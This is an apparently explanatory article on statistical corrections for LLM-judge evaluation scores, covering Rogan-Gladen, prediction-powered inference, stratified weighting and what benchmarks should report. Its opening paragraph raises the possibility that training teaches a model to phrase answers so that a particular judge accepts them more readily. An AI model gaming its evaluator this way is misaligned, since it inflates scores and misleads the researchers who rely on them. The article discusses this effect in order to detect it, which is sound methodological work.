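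Training can also change a model's style. Gemma-4's F1 rose from 0.061 to 0.101 after training on the silver lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote those lists and judged the results, so some of the improvement could come from Gemma-4 learning to phrase its answers in ways this judge readily accepts. Scoring the same answers with a judge from another model family, and having people label a sample of answers from before and after training, would show how much of the gain comes from better answers.

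## Correcting the scores and reporting them

Researchers who have measured a judge's error rates can use them to correct its scores. The observed rate equals J times the true rate plus a floor of 1 − specificity, so solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

Subtracting the floor removes the acceptances the judge would produce even if no answer matched the reference. The judge's mistakes also shrink the differences between scores, and dividing by J restores those differences.

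Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where the share of people who test positive can differ from the share who are ill. In November 2025, Lee and colleagues applied it to language-model judges and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

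### Correcting the overlap between peer reviews

Kim and colleagues used the correction to measure how often reviewers of the same paper repeat each other. GPT-5.4 rated 65,704 pairs of criticisms for similarity on the study's four-level scale, and the top two levels counted as similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 rated 61 of the 70 similar pairs as similar and 91 of the 94 others as not similar, which gives a sensitivity of 0.871, a specificity of 0.968 and a J of 0.840.

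With these rates, an observed 5% becomes about 2.2%, because false acceptances account for roughly 3 of the 5 points. An observed 25% becomes about 26%, because at that level the judge misses slightly more matches than it wrongly accepts. Anything below 3.2% becomes negative, and Kim and colleagues set such results to zero. These are the results for pairs from different reviewers:

| Who wrote the two criticisms | Pairs | Judge's rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
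|---|---|---|---|---|
| two AI reviewers | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |
| a human and an AI reviewer | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| two human reviewers | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |

The paper's introduction instead compares 21.0% for AI reviewers with 3.1% for humans. Both figures are corrected, but the 21.0% includes both levels of similarity, while the 3.1% leaves out criticisms that also share their evidence. The comparable human figure is 3.4%.

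In the paper's comparison, AI reviewers overlap about 3.5 times as often as humans do by the judge's raw labels, and about six times as often after correction. That increase depends on three false acceptances among 94 labelled pairs. With one false acceptance instead of three, the corrected human rate would be 5.7%. With five it would be 0.8%, and with six it would be negative.

The human figure is even less certain because of how the researchers chose the 164 pairs. They started from a survey that asked scientists what each AI reviewer had noticed that the other reviewers had missed. The 94 non-matches came from criticisms that the scientists listed as unique, and the researchers found the 70 matches by hand among the remaining AI criticisms. As a result, 85 pairs consist of two AI criticisms, 79 consist of an AI and a human criticism, and none consist of two human criticisms. Kim and colleagues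 acknowledge that they assume the same error rates for human pairs without having tested this.

The labelled non-matches are also harder to judge than most non-matches between human reviewers. In 27 of the 94 (29%), the two criticisms concern the same part of the paper, compared with about 9% of the non-matches between human reviewers. The published counts don't show which non-matches the judge wrongly accepted. If all three were among those 27, the judge would wrongly accept only about 1% of the human non-matches, and the corrected human rate would be 5.8%, almost the same as the raw 6.0%. AI reviewers would still overlap far more than human reviewers, but by a factor of less than four.

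Kim and colleagues also used the same 164 pairs to choose the judge. Two embedding models agreed with the human labels on 77% and 80% of the pairs, and six language models agreed on 89% to 93%. Four of the six tied for first, and they picked GPT-5.4 because it was the most accurate on the full four-level scale. Choosing and measuring a judge on the same pairs can overstate the chosen judge's accuracy, though probably not by much when four candidates tie.

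### Why a weak judge makes the correction unstable

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. If J is 0.5, an error of 1 point in the observed rate or the floor becomes an error of 2 points in the result. Variance is in squared units, so it grows as 1/J². The factor is about 1.4 for the peer-review judge, 4 for a J of 0.5 and 25 for a J of 0.2. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

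[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / J²

where *p* is the observed rate among *n* judged pairs and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ comes from *m*₀ labelled non-matches, and the sensitivity *q*₁ comes from *m*₁ labelled matches.

When matches are rare, the middle term contributes most of the variance. For the pairs of human criticisms, it contributes almost 99%, if the pairs are independent. The width of the interval therefore depends almost entirely on the 94 labelled non-matches, and judging ten times as many pairs would hardly narrow it.

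Lee and colleagues derive the best ratio of non-matches to matches to label, which is roughly (1/*p* − 1) times the square root of (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁). For the human pairs, this gives about eight non-matches for every match, while the study had 94 non-matches and 70 matches. Using the best ratio with the same total of 164 labels would have narrowed the interval by nearly a fifth. Researchers don't know *q*₀ and *q*₁ in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind.

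In the catalogue study, Ravikumar tried the correction on the share of recommended items that don't exist. For films, only three of the labelled recommendations were missing from the catalogue, too few to estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts such items. The corrected rates for three of the four models fell below zero, so Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main results. Setting the negative rates to zero would have hidden the problem. A published correction should include the value before any such adjustment, because a clearly negative rate is a sign that the judge's estimated error rates don't fit the data.

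### Stratified samples need weights here too

Error rates taken directly from a stratified sample can make the correction badly wrong. In the invented benchmark of 10,000 pairs, 5% truly match, the permissive judge accepts 7%, and the strict judge accepts 3%.

| Judge | Observed rate | Corrected with unweighted rates | Corrected with weighted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7.0% | −27% | 5.0% |
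| Strict | 3.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

The sample contains many near misses, so the permissive judge's unweighted specificity is only 0.74. That implies a floor of 26%, almost four times the rate the judge produces. The strict judge's result of 0.7% is more dangerous because it looks plausible.

Both weighted corrections return exactly 5.0%, but this doesn't confirm that the true rate is 5%. The weighted sample already gave that estimate, and correcting the same pairs only recovers it, along with any uncertainty about missed matches in the largest stratum. The correction becomes useful when researchers apply the error rates to new pairs, such as the outputs of a model released later.

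The published SciPaths error rates don't suit this correction because Chamoun and colleagues calculated them without weights. Gemini Flash has a specificity of about 0.70 in the sample and accepts about 8% of the pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions, so the corrected rate would be −33%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the corrected rate would be 1.5%. If that judge's precision of 0.90 carries over, this is far too low, because the true matches it accepts would already make up about 4.3% of all pairs.

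Comparing the floor with the tested models' acceptance rates would reveal the mismatch without new labels. A judge's false acceptances can't exceed its total acceptances, so the floor can't be higher than the lowest of those rates. The strict SciPaths judge credited only about 0.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's pairs. One-to-one matching may have removed a few accepted pairs from that count, but the 4% floor implied by the sample is still too high for that model.

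### Correcting each model with its own labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions. People and the judge both label the same random sample of one tested model's outputs. The average difference between their labels estimates the error in the judge's score for that model, so PPI doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

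In an invented example, the judge accepts 40% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. People label another 200, drawn at random from the same model's answers, and accept 35% of them, while the judge accepts 44% of the same 200. The judge overcounts by 9 points, so the corrected score is 40 − 9 = 31%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

corrected score = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

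The judge accepted 44% of the sample and 40% of the other answers, which suggests that the sample contains too many good answers. The weight λ determines how much to adjust for this. With λ = 1, the result is again 31%, and with λ = 0.6 it is 32.6%. Researchers calculate λ from the data to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the result is close to the human rate.

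For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent, in large samples, to weighting strata, which means measuring the human match rate separately among accepted and rejected outputs and weighting each rate by how common that verdict is. No other standard estimator that uses only these labels and verdicts has a smaller variance. A benchmark that has already weighted its strata separately for each tested model therefore has corrected match rates and doesn't need another formula.

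The same paper proves that even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Suppose people label a random sample from the invented benchmark, and the judge labels so many pairs that their number adds no uncertainty. Compared with using the human labels alone, Rogan-Gladen reduces the variance by 11% with the permissive judge and 3% with the strict one. PPI++ reduces it by 53% and 51%, about as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

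Neither Rogan-Gladen nor PPI++ helps much when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference* tested both on people's choices between responses from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was good enough on this kind of data for Rogan-Gladen to beat using the same number of human labels directly.

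The main advantage of Rogan-Gladen is its cost when the same error rates apply to many models:

| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| What people label | pairs from any suitable model | a random sample from each tested model |
| Labels for ten models, at 200 per set | 200 | 2,000 |
| Main assumption | the judge has the same error rates on every model | the labelled outputs represent that model's other outputs |
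| Effect of a poor judge | the result becomes unstable | the result moves towards the human rate |

Lee and colleagues tested these assumptions in a simulation where the tested model was right 50% of the time and the labelled answers came from a source that was right 25% to 75% of the time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI gave biased scores whenever the source's accuracy differed from the tested model's.

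Using PPI++ with labels from another model doesn't avoid this trade-off. Fiedler shows that the resulting estimate is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as Rogan-Gladen.

### When a correction makes the comparison worse

Fiedler's May 2026 test on MMLU-Pro shows what happens when the shared-error assumption fails. The biology part compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on 717 questions, a random third of which were used for calibration. The answer key provided the true labels. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the remaining questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, a true difference of +0.048. The table gives each method's estimate of that difference, with 95% intervals.

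| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen 2.5's error rates for both models | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, with as many labels as the shared correction | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
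| PPI++, with twice as many labels | +0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | +0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled its lead with one judge and nearly doubled it with the other. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the floor cancels out of the difference, leaving the raw gap divided by J. With Mistral Large, the corrected gap is −0.127 / 0.38, or about −0.33. As long as J is positive, dividing by it can enlarge the gap but can't change its sign, so a shared correction can't fix a wrong ranking.

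The judges' error rates differed between the two models' answers. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Using the judges' error rates on each model separately removed the false confidence, but J on Gemma 3's answers was so low that the intervals became useless.

PPI++ got the order right but overestimated the gap, and three of its four intervals exclude the true difference. This may be due to chance in which questions were used for calibration. With a poor judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled answers, and all four estimates came from the same random split. If Gemma 3 did unusually well on the calibration questions and Qwen 2.5 unusually badly, all four estimates would be too large. Doubling the labels within that split would narrow the intervals but might not move them closer to the true difference.

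The two models were almost tied in mathematics, with a true difference of +0.003. The raw scores favoured Qwen 2.5 by 0.046 and 0.038, and the shared correction increased this to 0.089 and 0.057, with all four intervals excluding zero. PPI++ gave differences of −0.009 and −0.008, with intervals that included zero. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing error rates. Passing that check is not enough to justify sharing, because the differences in J in mathematics were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still moved the estimates further from the true difference.

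The judges in this study saw the question and the model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, but no reference answer. They had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The missing reference helps explain their low J. A judge that compares answers with a reference has an easier task, so its corrections should be more stable, but they still involve dividing by J. If that judge accepts near misses more often from one model than another, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates won't change their ranking.

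### Why F1 needs whole tasks

These corrections work on averages of separate labels, such as the share of pairs the judge accepts. F1 under one-to-one matching isn't such an average, because the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the other verdicts in the same task. The judge's error rates don't describe this dependence, so correcting the share of accepted pairs from 7% to 5% doesn't show how many matched pairs to remove from the score.

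Evaluating search engines raises a milder version of this problem. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), people label individual documents, but the score is the share of relevant documents among the top results for each query. Standard PPI can't handle labels and scores at different levels, so the paper reformulates the problem before applying PPI. The problem is milder because each relevant document adds the same amount to its query's score, whereas the amount a pair adds in a one-to-one matching isn't fixed.

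The most direct solution is to label whole tasks. Researchers draw tasks at random, and people label every prediction-reference pair in them. The program then applies one-to-one matching twice, once with the human labels and once with the judge's, and compares the two scores for each task. A benchmark score that averages F1 over tasks is an ordinary average, so PPI can correct it.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and the judge gives a model an average F1 of 0.30. On 40 randomly chosen tasks, the average F1 is 0.32 with the judge's labels and 0.25 with the human labels, a difference of 0.07. The corrected score is therefore 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks, the correction has a standard error of about 0.024, so a rough 95% interval for the model's benchmark score is 0.18 to 0.28.

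Some benchmarks instead calculate F1 from the total number of matched pairs across all tasks. Researchers can then use the same labelled tasks to correct the average number of matched pairs per task, multiply it by the number of tasks and recompute F1. The only other values in the formula are the numbers of predictions and reference items, which they already know.

Labelling whole tasks takes a lot of work. With five predictions and four reference items in each task, 40 tasks contain 800 pairs for one model, although most are obvious non-matches that people can label quickly. To compare two models, researchers should label the same tasks for both and apply the correction to the difference between their scores. Differences in difficulty between tasks then affect both models and largely cancel out.

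If this costs too much, the benchmark can publish scores under two judges of different strictness, as Chamoun and colleagues did. The two scores show how much the result depends on strictness, but the true score may lie outside the range between them. Both scores can be too high or both too low, especially when the judges come from the same model family.

### Checks that need almost no labels

In the blind-spot study, Kumar and colleagues tested the judge on deliberately mismatched pairs, and it accepted 0 of 298 in one dataset and 3 of 300 in the other. These results limit its error rate on unrelated items quite tightly, with a 95% upper limit of about 1% for the first dataset and a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 2.9% for the second. Collecting 300 human-labelled non-matches would take far more work than mismatching pairs, and the peer-review study had only 94. But even a 1% error rate would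 mean 84 false acceptances among the invented benchmark's 8,400 clear non-matches.

In benchmarks like SciPaths, two tasks in the same field may need the same component, such as a pretrained language model, so someone should read the few mismatched pairs that the judge accepts. Researchers can use the resulting rate for clear non-matches but still need human labels for near misses.

A similar test for missed matches pairs each reference item with a paraphrase. A judge that rejects many of the paraphrases probably has a faulty prompt or is missing information. Accepting them all is weaker evidence that the judge has good recall, because a careful paraphrase is usually easier to recognise than an answer a model wrote without seeing the reference.

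Researchers can also run the judge several times on the same pairs. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test answer because its verdicts varied, but ran Gemma 4 only once because its verdicts were nearly constant. Repeated runs reveal random variation but not consistent bias, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### What to report

Many of the checks discussed so far can't be weighted or repeated because the papers leave out a few numbers. A benchmark that uses a matching judge should publish the following:

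| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Match criterion | the exact text that the annotators and the judge received, including the rules for partial matches and doubtful pairs |
| Judge | the model's exact version, the full prompt and settings, everything the judge saw, and the number of runs |
| Strata | the rule for each stratum, the number of pairs in it, the number sampled, and how the researchers drew them |
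| Counts | the human labels set against the judge's verdicts, separately for each stratum |
| Human agreement | how often annotators agreed before discussing the pairs, by stratum if possible |
| Judge's error rates | weighted precision, sensitivity and specificity, with intervals that allow for several pairs coming from one task |
| Error rates per tested model | sensitivity, specificity and J on each model's outputs, with intervals, even if they are wide |
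| Benchmark scores | raw and corrected scores side by side, the correction method, and whether the models shared error rates |
| Second judge | scores and rankings for the same outputs under a judge of different strictness, preferably from another model family |

The intervals also need a short note on what they cover, because readers can't tell from the numbers alone. An interval that accounts only for the choice of test questions will be much narrower than one that also accounts for the human labels. When the judge's J is low or clearly differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

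If there is room for only one table, it should give the counts by stratum and the size of each stratum. Readers can use these to calculate the weighted error rates, J, κ and rough intervals. Publishing the labelled pairs is better still, because when a company withdraws the judge model, researchers can run its replacement on the same pairs and measure the new error rates without relabelling them.
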